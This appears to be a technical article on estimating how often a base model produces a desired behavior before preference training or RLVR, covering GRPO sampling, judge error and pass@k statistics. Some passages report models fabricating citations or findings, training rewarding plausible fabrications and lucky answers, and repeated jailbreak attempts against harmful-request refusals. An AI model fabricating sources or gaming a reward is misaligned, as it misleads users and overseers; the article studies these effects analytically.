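# Estimating how much probability a base model assigns to desired behaviors

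## What is being estimated and why it matters for preference training

A language model assigns a probability to every text that could follow a given prompt. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. Sampling means drawing tokens one at a time at random according to these probabilities until the response ends, so the same prompt can yield different responses. A behavior may appear in one response out of five or one in five million. Estimating the probability of a desired behavior means estimating the total probability of all responses that show it.

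The estimate is useful before a round of training whose result a developer wants to predict. The base model is the model before that training. Usually it comes straight from pretraining, in which it learned to predict a very large body of text. Sometimes the developer has already fine-tuned it on demonstrations, which are example responses by people or another model.

Preference training works from judgments of which response is better. In the classical recipe, which Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, set out, the developer samples two responses to each prompt and a person or another AI system picks the better one. The developer fits a reward model to many such choices, so that it gives any response a score, and then uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward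 model and adjusts the language model on the pairs themselves. Both methods keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and penalize departures from it. The quantity to maximize is

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

where the KL divergence is the average, over responses from the trained model, of the logarithm of how much more likely the trained model makes them than the reference model does. The number β sets the price of departing.

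*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training that keeps the same objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function, which automatically checks whether a response passes or fails. The check may compare a final answer with a known one or run a piece of code. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, also includes checks for simple constraints on the output, such as refusals to answer. Most of the direct evidence on how starting probabilities relate to training results comes from RLVR on mathematics, so applying it to training on human preferences requires a further inference.

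### The success probability

Suppose a developer asks a base model to summarize the findings of a paper that does not exist. The desired behavior is to say that there is no such paper. Many responses would succeed, such as a flat denial, a polite one, or one that offers a real paper on the same subject. The success probability p(x) is the sum of the probabilities of all successful responses, given the prompt x. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) writes p(x) as the expected value of a verdict that is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The verdict comes from a judge, which can be an answer checker, a reward model, a model with a rubric, or a person.

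If p(x) = 0.002, for example, then on average one response in 500 states that the paper does not exist, and the rest do something else, such as inventing findings.

The number is hypothetical, but the situation does occur. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made more than 60,000 names of non-existent things by recombining parts of real names, then asked models about them. Results varied widely across six widely used models. Llama 3.1 8B gave information about the non-existent thing in 7.3% of its answers, and Gemma 3 12B did so in 73.3%. These models were instruction-tuned, so the rates don't show how their base models behave.

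In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to open models at several stages of training and found that citation fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% with post-training. The low starting figure is not evidence of candor, since a response without citations cannot contain a fake one, and models almost never abstained even when the prompt permitted it. Naboulsi did not vary the reward during training, so the cause of the rise remains open. The result is still a reason for caution about the example, because an estimate of p(x) helps predict the effect of training only if training rewards the behavior the judge counted. An evaluator who favors responses that appear well sourced, without checking the sources, rewards a different behavior.

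### Three quantities that people take for p(x)

The success probability p(x) is the total probability of all acceptable responses, not the probability of one particular response. Suppose the base model gives a good forty-token answer an average (geometric mean) probability of one half per token. The whole answer then has probability 2^(−40), or about one in a trillion. This is consistent with p(x) = 0.002 because an immense number of acceptable wordings contribute to the total. Scoring an expert's demonstration under the base model therefore gives only a lower bound on p(x), often one too loose to be useful. The direct way to estimate p(x) is to sample many responses and let the judge count successes.

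The probability of a behavior equals the likelihood of a single demonstration when a prompt has only one correct response. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, make this assumption for a simplified class of models. They prove that if the base model gives the correct response probability α, the number of reward checks needed to make the model reliable grows in proportion to 1/α. Their theorem gives a precise reason why the starting probability should matter, but when a behavior has thousands of acceptable wordings, using the likelihood of a single demonstration as α would greatly overstate the difficulty.

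Much of the theory uses the ratio of the probability that a good policy gives to a response to the probability that the base model gives to it. (A policy is a model viewed as a rule for producing responses.) In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) call the largest such ratio the coverage coefficient and informally interpret it as the number of responses one must draw from the base model before a high reward turns up by chance. The ratio depends on which good policy one chooses. If that policy nearly always uses one stock sentence to report that a paper does not exist, and the base model almost never uses that wording, the ratio is very large even if p(x) is 0.002. The likelihood of a demonstration under the base model gives only the denominator. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) define a coverage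 profile based on the same ratio and note that the ratio generally cannot be estimated, because the good policy's probabilities are unknown. They name one exception, where the good policy is a model whose probabilities can be read, such as a teacher whose outputs a smaller model learns to imitate.

The last quantity is the share of prompts on which a behavior appears. Benchmarks report this share, usually from a single response per prompt, and it estimates the average of p(x) over the prompts. The average doesn't show how the probability is spread across prompts. Llama's 7.3% in *PhantomBench* would be the same if the model fabricated 7.3% of the time on every prompt, or always on about one prompt in fourteen and never on the rest. The difference matters for training because repeated sampling on any prompt soon produces both good and bad responses to compare in the first case, but never does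 in the second. The share also rises with the number of responses sampled per prompt. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled responses succeeds, averaged over prompts, and at large k it can be high for a model whose single responses are mostly wrong.

Even the wording of the question affects p(x), which is why the notation includes x. Across the six models, Jung and Gonen found fabricated answers to 16.2% of questions that asked whether something existed and 33.4% of questions that asked what it meant.

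### What training sees when p(x) is small

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR, samples a group of G responses to each prompt, scores them, and compares each score with the group's average. For pass-or-fail rewards, Mroueh gives a response's weight as its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. With one success among eight responses, the mean is 1/8, the success gets a weight of about +2.65, and each failure gets about −0.38, so the update pushes strongly toward the one successful response.

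If none of the eight succeeds, every reward equals the mean, so every weight is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* states this as a formal proposition. The weights are also zero when all eight succeed, but that is harmless because there is nothing left to learn on the prompt.

How often does a group come up empty? If the draws are independent, each one fails with probability 1 − p, and all G fail with probability

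(1 − p)^G

For p = 0.002 and G = 8, the chance that a group contains no success is 98.4%, so only about one group in 63 contains any. If training on other prompts leaves p unchanged, a training run that visits the prompt three times, with eight samples each time, has a 95% chance of never sampling the desired behavior on it. Larger groups help roughly in proportion to their size. When p is small, the chance of at least one success is close to G times p, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes. That chance is about 12% with 64 samples and about 40% with 256.

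That last figure puts the example at the very edge of what Zhou calls boundary prompts, on which the base model has a success probability below 0.10 but a chance above 40% of at least one success in 256 tries. Zhou acknowledges that these thresholds are conventions, but a developer can often find the behavior on such a prompt in 256 samples, while the eight samples in a training step usually don't include it.

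Successes are also rare in training on pairwise judgments. Two responses sampled from the base model include at least one success with probability 0.4%, so a thousand prompts like this one would yield about four useful pairs. Unlike in RLVR, the other 996 pairs can still affect training, because a person or a reward model can prefer one fabricated summary to another, and training then favors the more pleasing fabrication. This comparison follows from how the methods work rather than from an experiment, and the group calculation comes from research on automatic checkers.

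### What the objective would give if nothing had to be found

One might conclude that a behavior with p = 0.002 is too rare for training to bring out. The objective implies the opposite. Its exact solution is well known, and Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works it out for rewards of 0 and 1. Take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by e^(reward/β), and rescale so that everything sums to one. Failures have reward 0, so their factor is 1. Successes all have the same factor, e^(1/β). The success probability therefore becomes

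p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

which is easier to grasp as odds: the odds of success, p/(1 − p), go up by a factor of e^(1/β).

With β = 0.1, the factor is e^10, or about 22,000. It raises the odds in the example from 0.002/0.998, or roughly 1 to 499, to about 44 to 1. The model that maximizes the objective would admit about 98% of the time that the paper does not exist.

The optimum still depends on the starting probability. At the same β, a behavior that starts at one in ten thousand reaches about 69%, and one that starts at one in a million reaches 2%. A developer could lower β to compensate, and Dymetman shows that as β approaches zero, the optimum approaches full success from any starting probability above zero. At an ordinary-looking β, the objective itself does not prevent a behavior that starts at 0.002 from becoming likely.

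In theory, then, the answer is 98%, but in practice 98.4% of groups carry no information. They differ because the exact solution weights every possible response by its reward, including those that nobody has sampled yet, whereas a training run learns only from the responses it samples. Mroueh proves that under GRPO the success probability settles above its starting value whenever that value is above zero, but the proof likewise takes the success probability at each step as known. The actual algorithm uses the fraction of successes in the group instead, which in the example is nearly always zero. Real training may miss the optimum for other reasons (Dymetman stresses that the network may be unable to represent it), but with a behavior this rare, the first problem is sampling it at all.

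In the optimum for the example, each good response is about 489 times as likely as in the base model. This factor is the coverage ratio for the prompt. Foster and colleagues prove, for a simplified class of models, that any algorithm that learns by drawing samples needs at least on the order of that many draws, or e^(1/β) draws if that is fewer (for a maximum reward of 1). Here 489 is much smaller than e^(1/β). It is also close to 1/p(x) = 500, the average number of draws needed to get a first good response, so a developer can measure p(x) and use 1/p(x) as a good approximation of the coverage ratio, which they can't measure directly.

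A theorem by Xie and colleagues covers preference data too. It concerns online DPO, which keeps collecting judgments on fresh responses from the model in training. They construct a worst case with only two possible responses, in which the reference model rarely gives the better one. Training then stays well short of the optimum for up to ½·e^(1/(8β)) rounds, or about 134,000 at β = 0.01, with a probability that does not shrink as β does. The proof requires β below about 0.087, so it does not cover the value of 0.1 in the example.

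### A warning and not a verdict

This arithmetic treats each prompt in isolation and holds p(x) fixed until the first success. Real training updates one set of parameters on many prompts, and progress on some can raise the success probability on others. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a graph-search task on which the base model never produced a correct answer. Training stalled, as the formula predicts. Methods meant to help, with denser rewards, incentives for diversity and better assignment of credit to individual steps, did not solve the problem. When they added easier instances of the task to the training data without changing the algorithm, the model eventually solved the hard instances as well.

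A developer who measured p(x) on the hard instances beforehand would have correctly expected trouble, but the task was not hopeless. There are other ways to raise a low starting value. Zhou mentions distillation, or training on another model's responses, as a way to introduce good responses that the base model hardly ever samples. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu show that giving a reward at every step, rather than one at the end, can remove a resource requirement that otherwise grows exponentially with response length. In the example of the missing paper, asking directly whether the paper exists is a plausible source of easier prompts. Jung and Gonen's models fabricated about half as often on such questions as on ones that assumed the paper existed. Successes on the direct question might carry over to the request for a summary, in which case a value of 0.002 measured on that request alone would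 understate what training could reach.

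## Defining the behavior and preparing the measurement

Even for a fixed model and request, the figure of 0.002 for the missing paper depends on what the judge accepts and on how the developer prompts and samples the model. Any of these choices can change the figure several-fold, apart from any random variation.

### What counts as a success

A response might warn that the paper may not exist and then summarize its "likely findings" anyway. A developer who mainly wants candor might accept this, but one who mainly wants to stop invented findings would not. If 0.2% of responses deny that the paper exists and another 0.6% hedge and then invent findings, p(x) is 0.002 under a strict definition that counts only the denials and 0.008 under a loose one that counts both. Either definition is legitimate, but the developer should choose one before reading any samples, and it should match what training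 will reward.

The simplest judge is a program that searches for phrases such as "does not exist". It would miss "I can find no record of this paper", and it would pass a fabricated summary that says a cure for a disease does not exist. Established checkers make both kinds of error. Unit tests for code can miss edge cases, and answer checkers for mathematics often recognize only some of the valid responses, as *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that 35 of 122 programming problems had official solutions that failed the official tests. It also describes a grade-school arithmetic problem with a wrong reference answer, which Llama-3-70B-Instruct never matched in 10,000 attempts.

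A reward model returns a score, so the developer has to choose a threshold. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) uses a procedure that would work here. It collects incorrect responses, sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of them would pass, and then measures how many right and wrong responses pass on other problems. It also checks how well the scores separate right from wrong responses on problems with a pass rate below 0.2, which are closer to the case of a rare behavior.

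A language model with a written rubric can judge meaning as well as wording, but it has its own biases. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) include among these a preference for the judge's own outputs. They also note that slight changes in a response's wording can substantially change reward-model scores.

### Judge error on a rare behavior

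Suppose the judge for the missing paper recognizes 90% of the honest answers and wrongly passes 1% of the others. The first number is its sensitivity, τ, and the second its false-positive rate, f. For most purposes this would be a good judge. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives the share of responses that such a judge accepts as

s = τp + f(1 − p)

With p = 0.002, honest answers contribute 0.0018 to the rate at which the judge accepts responses, and the rest contribute 0.00998. The observed rate is therefore about 1.2%, six times the true one, and only about 15% of the accepted responses are honest. Over 100 samples, the chance that the judge accepts at least one response is 69%, but the chance of at least one honest answer is 18%. A developer who trusted the judge would conclude that a moderate search could easily find the behavior.

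Solving the equation for p gives the correction:

p = (s − f) / (τ − f)

Here that is (0.01178 − 0.01) / 0.89, which recovers 0.002. But the numerator is a small difference between two larger numbers, so small errors in f change the estimate a lot. Using 0.9% for f would give 0.0031, using 1.1% would give 0.0009, and using 1.2% would give a negative estimate. Estimating f with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 10,000 reliably labeled failures. Even with τ and f known exactly, estimating p with a standard error of a quarter of its value takes about 59,000 samples, compared with 8,000 for a perfect judge.

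It usually takes less work for a person to read the responses the judge accepts. Out of 10,000 samples, the judge would accept about 118, of which about 18 would turn out to be honest. Dividing 18 by 10,000 gives 0.0018, and dividing that by the sensitivity of 90% gives 0.002, with no need to know f. The developer still has to estimate the sensitivity. Reading rejected responses is a poor way to do this, since only about two of the 9,882 would be honest answers that the judge missed. The developer can instead collect honest answers from people or other models and count how many the judge accepts. These may differ from the base model's own honest answers, but an error in the sensitivity would have a limited effect. Using 80% instead of 90% would change the estimate only from 0.002 to 0.00225.

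If there are too many hits to read, prediction-powered inference is an option. It averages the judge's verdicts on all the responses and adjusts the result by the judge's mean error on a smaller set that people have labeled. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) lists it among the methods that reduce the number of labels needed to estimate a single score.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows how false positives limit accuracy when a system samples programs until one passes its tests. Stroebl et al. used the short test suites of two coding benchmarks to select programs and much longer hidden suites to check whether those programs were correct. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed, so even unlimited attempts could not bring a weak model up to the accuracy of one attempt by a sufficiently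 strong one. The share of wrong programs also rose with the number of attempts, because the easy tasks dropped out after a few tries and the hard ones remained. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models analyzed. Stroebl et al. tested only code and assumed that the tests used for selection never rejected a correct program.

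*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* adds the case of a judge that both accepts wrong responses and rejects right ones. Its formula implies that, for the missing paper, a system that returns a random accepted response would be right at most 15% of the time, however many responses it sampled.

Some authors use "false-positive rate" for the share of accepted responses that are wrong. In the example that share is 85%, while f is 1%. The share depends on p, so it can differ before and after training. If training raised the true rate from 0.2% to 50%, only about 1% of the responses accepted by the same judge would be wrong. An imperfect judge therefore inflates the base model's results far more than the trained model's.

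### Right answers from wrong reasoning

This kind of inflation is at issue in a dispute over mathematics, where the usual checker tests only the final answer. Answers in the AIME, an American competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Models do better than random guessing, but not necessarily by reasoning well. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the base model Qwen2.5-32B attempted a problem about a rhombus with its corners on a hyperbola. The model assumed without justification that the rhombus was a square and made further errors, but still arrived at the correct answer of 480.

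To exclude such cases, Wen and colleagues introduced CoT-Pass@K, a version of pass@k that counts a response as correct only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning before the answer) are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version that had gone through RLVR. When only final answers were checked, the base model caught up as the number of samples grew. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had found the same pattern across many models. By CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of samples up to 1,024. Its advantage was less apparent on two easier benchmarks, and it had none on a third, Minerva.

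How reliable this is depends on the stricter judge, a language model with eight billion parameters. Wen and colleagues ran it three times on each response and reported results for responses that passed at least once, at least twice, or all three times. They calculate that requiring three passes cubes the false-positive rate, which would reduce 1% to one in a million. That holds only if the three errors are independent. But a model that accepts a plausible but wrong argument once is likely to accept it again, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* points out that repeated verdicts on the same response are not independent.

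In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had human annotators check solutions step by step for skipped steps and for logical, calculation and conceptual errors. Three models that were strong at the time, including GPT-4o, were poor at finding the solutions the annotators had marked as flawed. Wen and colleagues used a newer model trained to reason at length and checked some of its verdicts on hard problems by hand. That supports their result, but case studies don't provide the values of τ and f needed for a correction.

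Human checks suggest a lower rate of lucky answers from base models. Yue and colleagues read every chain of thought that had led to a correct answer on the hardest problems a model could solve, those with an average accuracy above zero but below 5%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the base model had at least one sound chain for 24 of 25 such problems. For the 2024 AIME, they first asked a base model for answers without any reasoning and dropped the problems it answered correctly at a low but nonzero rate, which left 18 of the 30. The base model then had at least one sound chain for five of the six hardest solvable problems, after excluding one ambiguous case.

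These counts are compatible with those of Wen and colleagues. One sound chain is enough to show that the ability is present, but most of the correct answers to that problem could still be lucky. *Large Language Monkeys* gives a more direct estimate of the share of correct answers that come from sound reasoning. It graded 105 chains behind correct answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K and found over 90% sound. Among problems with a pass rate of at most 10%, 11 of 12 chains were sound, excluding the problem with a wrong reference answer. GSM8K is much easier than the AIME, so the share may differ on competition problems.

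Both rates help a developer predict the effect of training. RLVR on mathematics usually rewards only the final answer, so the answer-only rate shows how often training will have something to reward. The stricter rate shows how much of that reward will go to sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues prove that, with large groups, GRPO makes sound reasoning more likely as long as sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. This condition is τ > f in the notation above, and even the judge of the missing paper meets it easily.

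But the theorem concerns the average unsound response, and an unsound response that passes the checker gets the same positive weight as a sound one. In the example, training would reinforce five or six fabrications for every honest answer. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that RLVR can reinforce bad reasoning when their condition fails. After 180 steps of their training run, nearly all responses to many of the easier training questions passed the checker, yet a substantial fraction of these still contained flawed reasoning.

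### Choosing the prompts and presenting them to a base model

The prompts for the measurement should come from the set that training will use, or from the same source. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on 9.9% of single attempts at the 2,000 competition problems used for training and 10.2% at 821 held-out problems from the same collection. Its success rate on MATH500, another mathematics benchmark, was 34.5%, so using that benchmark to estimate the starting rate on the training problems would have overstated it more than threefold.

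Public benchmarks may also have been part of the pretraining data, in which case the model can recall a solution it could not have worked out. Wen and colleagues raise this possibility for the easier benchmarks and put more trust in the 2025 AIME, which appeared after their base model's training cutoff. For their own training run, they measured the training questions directly by sampling 64 responses to each of about 17,000 questions.

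Given only a question, a base model may add more questions or drift into something else. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, put eight worked examples before each question when they tested base models, because these models could not reliably follow instructions. Eight gave the best results of the numbers they tried. After training, they tested the models with no examples.

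Yue and colleagues gave the base models no examples, since examples might affect their reasoning. They used the same prompt as in training, which for some models included a chat template with markers for system and user turns. The base models often produced unformatted or nonsensical text but still solved hard problems when sampled enough times.

For predicting training, the most important measurement uses the same prompt as training, including the chat template, because reinforcement learning draws its samples from that prompt. A second measurement with examples in the prompt helps to explain a low result. If the rate were 0.2% without examples and 5% with them, much of the difficulty would probably be that the model doesn't recognize the task, and a short round of fine-tuning on demonstrations might fix that. The examples should show the format but not the behavior. If one of the eight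 examples showed an assistant denying that some other paper exists, the result would partly measure the model's tendency to copy.

### Temperature and truncation

Most sampling software can change the model's probabilities before it draws a token. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 1 the probabilities are unchanged, and lower values favor tokens that are already likely. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their total probability reaches a chosen value, such as 0.95, and sets the probability of the rest to zero.

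Suppose the success of the response to the request about the missing paper depends on its first word. The model gives 98% to "The", which leads into an invented summary, and 2% to "No", which leads to a denial in one case out of ten, so p(x) = 0.002. At a temperature of 0.6, the probability of "No" falls from 2% to about 0.15%, and the success probability falls by the same factor of 13. With top-p at 0.95, "The" alone exceeds the limit, so "No" gets a probability of zero and even a million samples would contain no success. Zero would be the correct estimate for the truncated distribution but not for the model, and no correction could recover the removed probability from those samples.

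Yue and colleagues evaluated their models at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, but sampled at a temperature of 1.0 in their own training runs. They wanted to evaluate each model at its best, and the base model's results got worse above 1.0 as its text became less coherent. A lower temperature can raise the success rate on a long derivation, where one wrong token can spoil everything after it, but it can lower the success rate for a rare behavior that depends on an unlikely choice of words.

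An estimate meant to predict training should use the training run's sampling settings. The previous section's formula for the training optimum also uses the reference model's own probabilities, which means a temperature of 1 and no truncation.

### Length limits and answer format

A response that reaches the length limit before giving its answer counts as a failure, even if it would have been correct. Yue and colleagues allowed 16,384 tokens in evaluation but 8,192 in their training runs, so a correct 10,000-token solution from the base model could count as a success in the estimate but receive no reward in training. *Give Up to Get More* found that prompts with lower pass rates produce longer outputs, so a tight limit cuts off more responses on the prompts where successes are already scarce. It also found that correct responses are shorter on average than incorrect ones, so the limit probably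 cuts off a smaller share of correct responses than of all responses.

The developer can bound the share of successes missed because of the length limit by counting unfinished responses separately. If 0.2% of responses succeed and 5% reach the limit, the success probability without a limit is between 0.2% and 5.2%, apart from sampling error. Continuing a random sample of the unfinished responses would narrow that range with little extra computation.

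Format causes a similar confusion. A checker that looks for a number in a box will reject a correct answer written in a sentence, and a base model that was not trained on the required format may rarely produce it. Wen and colleagues suspect that a related mismatch explains the lack of improvement on Minerva. Many of its problems involve physics and free-form answers, whereas the training data consisted of mathematics problems with integer answers.

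Scoring the same samples with both the training checker and a more lenient reading distinguishes a lack of ability from a failure to follow the format. The checker's pass rate is the success rate at the start of training. If the lenient rate is much higher, the model has the ability but often gets the format wrong. Training can correct this directly when it also rewards correct formatting, as Bansal and colleagues' training did.

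## Sampling repeatedly and counting successes

The developer fixes the judge, the prompt and the sampling settings, draws n responses, and estimates p(x) by dividing the number of successes, c, by n. This estimate is unbiased for any n, and its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Most mistakes come later, when the developer uses the count to estimate pass@k or concludes from a count of zero that the probability is zero.

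### From a count to pass@k

On a single prompt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Substituting the observed success rate c/n for p gives an estimate that is too low on average when k is above 1. Suppose p is 0.5 and the developer draws two responses to estimate pass@2, whose true value is 75%. The formula gives 0% if both responses fail, 75% if one succeeds, and 100% if both succeed. These outcomes have probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, so the average estimate is 62.5%. The bias arises because overestimating p lowers the failure term (1 − p)^k by less than underestimating p by the same amount raises it, so errors that average out in c/n still pull the pass@k estimate down.

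The standard estimator avoids this:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) credits the estimator to Mark Chen and colleagues, who introduced the programming benchmark HumanEval in 2021. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k responses from the n sampled that contain no success. Any k responses picked without regard to their verdicts are k independent tries, so they include a success with probability exactly 1 − (1 − p)^k. The estimator averages over all groups of k, so it is also correct on average. In the example with two responses, it gives 0 a quarter of the time and 100% otherwise, which averages to 75%.

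Now take 256 responses with three successes. Pass@1 is 3/256, or 1.2%. For pass@64 the fraction simplifies to one factor per success:

(192/256) × (191/255) × (190/254) ≈ 0.42

The first factor is the chance that a random group of 64 leaves out the first success, and each later factor is the chance that it also leaves out the next one. This gives a pass@64 of about 58%, whereas putting 3/256 into the simple formula would give 53%. The estimator works only for k up to n, and when k exceeds the number of failures, the estimate is 1 because every group must contain a success.

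All of this assumes independent attempts at the same prompt. Kazdan and colleagues point out that this excludes procedures in which later attempts use the results of earlier ones, such as repairing a program after seeing its error messages.

### What small counts leave open

An estimate of 58% from three successes is much less certain than it looks. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval contains every value of p for which the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one and the probability of a count at least as low are both at least 2.5%. For 3 successes out of 256, it runs from 0.24% to 3.4%. Because pass@64 rises with p, the developer can convert the two endpoints directly, which gives an interval of 14% to 89% for pass@64. The textbook shortcut of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors works badly here because it gives −0.15% to 2.5% for p, where the lower limit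 is impossible and the upper limit is too low.

Suppose none of the 256 responses succeeds. The estimator then gives 0 at every k, but blank batches are common even when p is above zero. For the missing paper, about 60% of batches of 256 would contain no success. The largest p that leaves a batch blank at least 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)^256 = 0.05

which is about 1.2%. This is the upper limit at 95% confidence, and 3/n is a good approximation to it for any large n. A prompt that the model "never solved" in 256 tries may therefore have a success probability nearly six times that of the missing paper. At that value about 9% of training groups of eight would contain a success.

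The label is even weaker with fewer samples. In *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*, Liu, Qian and Chen (2026) sort training problems into those a model solves in its single deployed response, those it solves only within K sampled responses, and those it solves in neither way. They note that the model may still give some probability to a correct response on problems in the last group, because the search was finite. K is 8 in their main experiments, and eight failures alone are compatible with a success probability of up to 31%.

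Sorting prompts by their success counts introduces another error if the developer then reuses those counts to estimate pass@k or the average success rate. Imagine 1,000 prompts like the missing-paper prompt, all with p = 0.002, and 256 responses to each. About 400 prompts would have at least one success. If the developer kept only those and reused the same responses, they would calculate a pass@256 of 100% by construction and an average success rate of 0.5%, two and a half times the true rate. Fresh samples from the same model would include a success on only about 40% of the selected prompts. A developer who drew the fresh samples from a trained model would therefore see a large drop in pass@256, even if training had changed nothing. Zhou, who studies losses of this kind on boundary prompts, guards against this error by classifying prompts with one set of base-model responses and estimating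 pass@k with another.

### How many samples to take

The right n depends on the use. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, a developer needs about 3/p responses, or 1,497 for the missing paper. Measuring p takes more responses. When p is small, the standard error as a fraction of p is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of successes. Sixteen expected successes give a standard error of about a quarter of p, which requires the 8,000 responses mentioned earlier for a perfect judge. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of p requires 100 expected successes, or 50,000 responses.

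For a repeated-sampling curve, n should be well above the largest k of interest. At k = n, the batch contains only one group of k samples, so the estimate for a single prompt is 1 if any sample succeeds and 0 if none does. Kazdan and colleagues give the variance in this case as (1 − p)^n − (1 − p)^(2n). For p = 0.002 and n = 256, the true pass@256 is 40% and the standard deviation of the estimate is 49 percentage points. The standard deviation falls slowly as n grows. On a prompt where the true pass@k is 50% and k is large, it is 50 points with n = k, about 22 with n = 4k and about 13 with n = 10k.

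Averaging over prompts reduces this noise. Zhou plots curves up to k = 256 from 256 responses per prompt, so the last point is the noisiest for boundary prompts. With 100 prompts like the missing-paper prompt, that point would have a standard deviation of about five percentage points. With 3,000, the standard deviation would be about one percentage point.

The developer should also fix n in advance. Sampling until the first success and dividing 1 by the number of responses drawn badly overstates p on average, because an early success produces a very high estimate. At p = 0.002, the average estimate is 1.2%, six times the true value. Someone who prefers to sample until successes appear can get an estimate that is correct on average by waiting for r successes, with r at least 2, and dividing r − 1 by the number of responses minus one.

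### Why an average over prompts behaves differently

For a single prompt, pass@k rises within a fairly narrow range of k. At p = 0.002, it is 5% after 26 tries and 95% after about 1,500. Pass@k for a set of prompts can take far more tries to rise, even if the average success probability is high.

Two sets of prompts can have the same average p of 0.1 but different distributions of p. In one, every prompt has p = 0.1. In the other, p follows a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 with density proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1). With α = 0.5 and β = 4.5, the mean is 0.1, but 23% of prompts have a p below 0.01 and 7% have one below 0.001. The table gives the share of prompts in each set that remain unsolved after k tries.

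| Tries (k) | p = 0.1 on every prompt | p spread as Beta(0.5, 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 55% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 20% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 6.5% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 2.1% |

The two sets have the same pass@1 but would cause different problems in training. A group of eight responses contains no success 43% of the time in the first set and 59% in the second, where the groups with no success also repeatedly come from the same prompts. Pooling the counts of all prompts before applying the estimator would hide this difference, since the pooled success rate is 10% in both sets. The correct order is to estimate pass@k for each prompt and then average the estimates.

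Differences between prompts also widen the interval around an average. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, drew 32 responses to each of 100 grade-school math problems. For one trained model, pass@1 was 63.0%, and resampling the problems gave a 95% interval from 56.5% to 68.7%. Drawing more responses to the same 100 problems would hardly narrow this interval. If the 3,200 responses had been independent draws with the same p, the interval would have been only about 1.7 points either way.

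This difference between one prompt and many also explains a regularity in published repeated-sampling curves. *Large Language Monkeys*, which took up to 10,000 samples per problem, found that average success kept rising over several orders of magnitude of k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, state its finding as

−log(average pass@k) ≈ a·k^(−b)

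with constants a and b that depend on the model and the benchmark. A relation of this form, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another, is a power law. When most prompts are solved, the left side is nearly equal to the unsolved share. Work on jailbreaking, where an attacker tries repeatedly to make a model comply with harmful requests, had found the same pattern.

Schaeffer and colleagues found this puzzling because, on any single prompt, the probability that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially and so faster than any power of k. They checked the individual curves for the Pythia models on 128 competition problems and for several commercial and open models on 159 harmful requests. Each curve declined exponentially, and the power law appeared only when the curves were averaged.

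Their explanation is that a few very hard prompts dominate the average at large k. After k tries, the prompts that remain unsolved are mostly those with p below roughly 1/k. If the density of prompts near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the share below 1/k is proportional to k^(−b), and the unsolved share follows the same power. Schaeffer and colleagues prove this, and they also prove the converse under mild conditions: a power law in k with exponent b requires a density of that form near zero. For a beta distribution the unsolved share is

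Γ(α + β)·Γ(β + k) / (Γ(β)·Γ(α + β + k))

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. At large k this is proportional to k^(−α). With α = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in tries cuts the unsolved share tenfold, as between the rows for 100 and 10,000 in the table.

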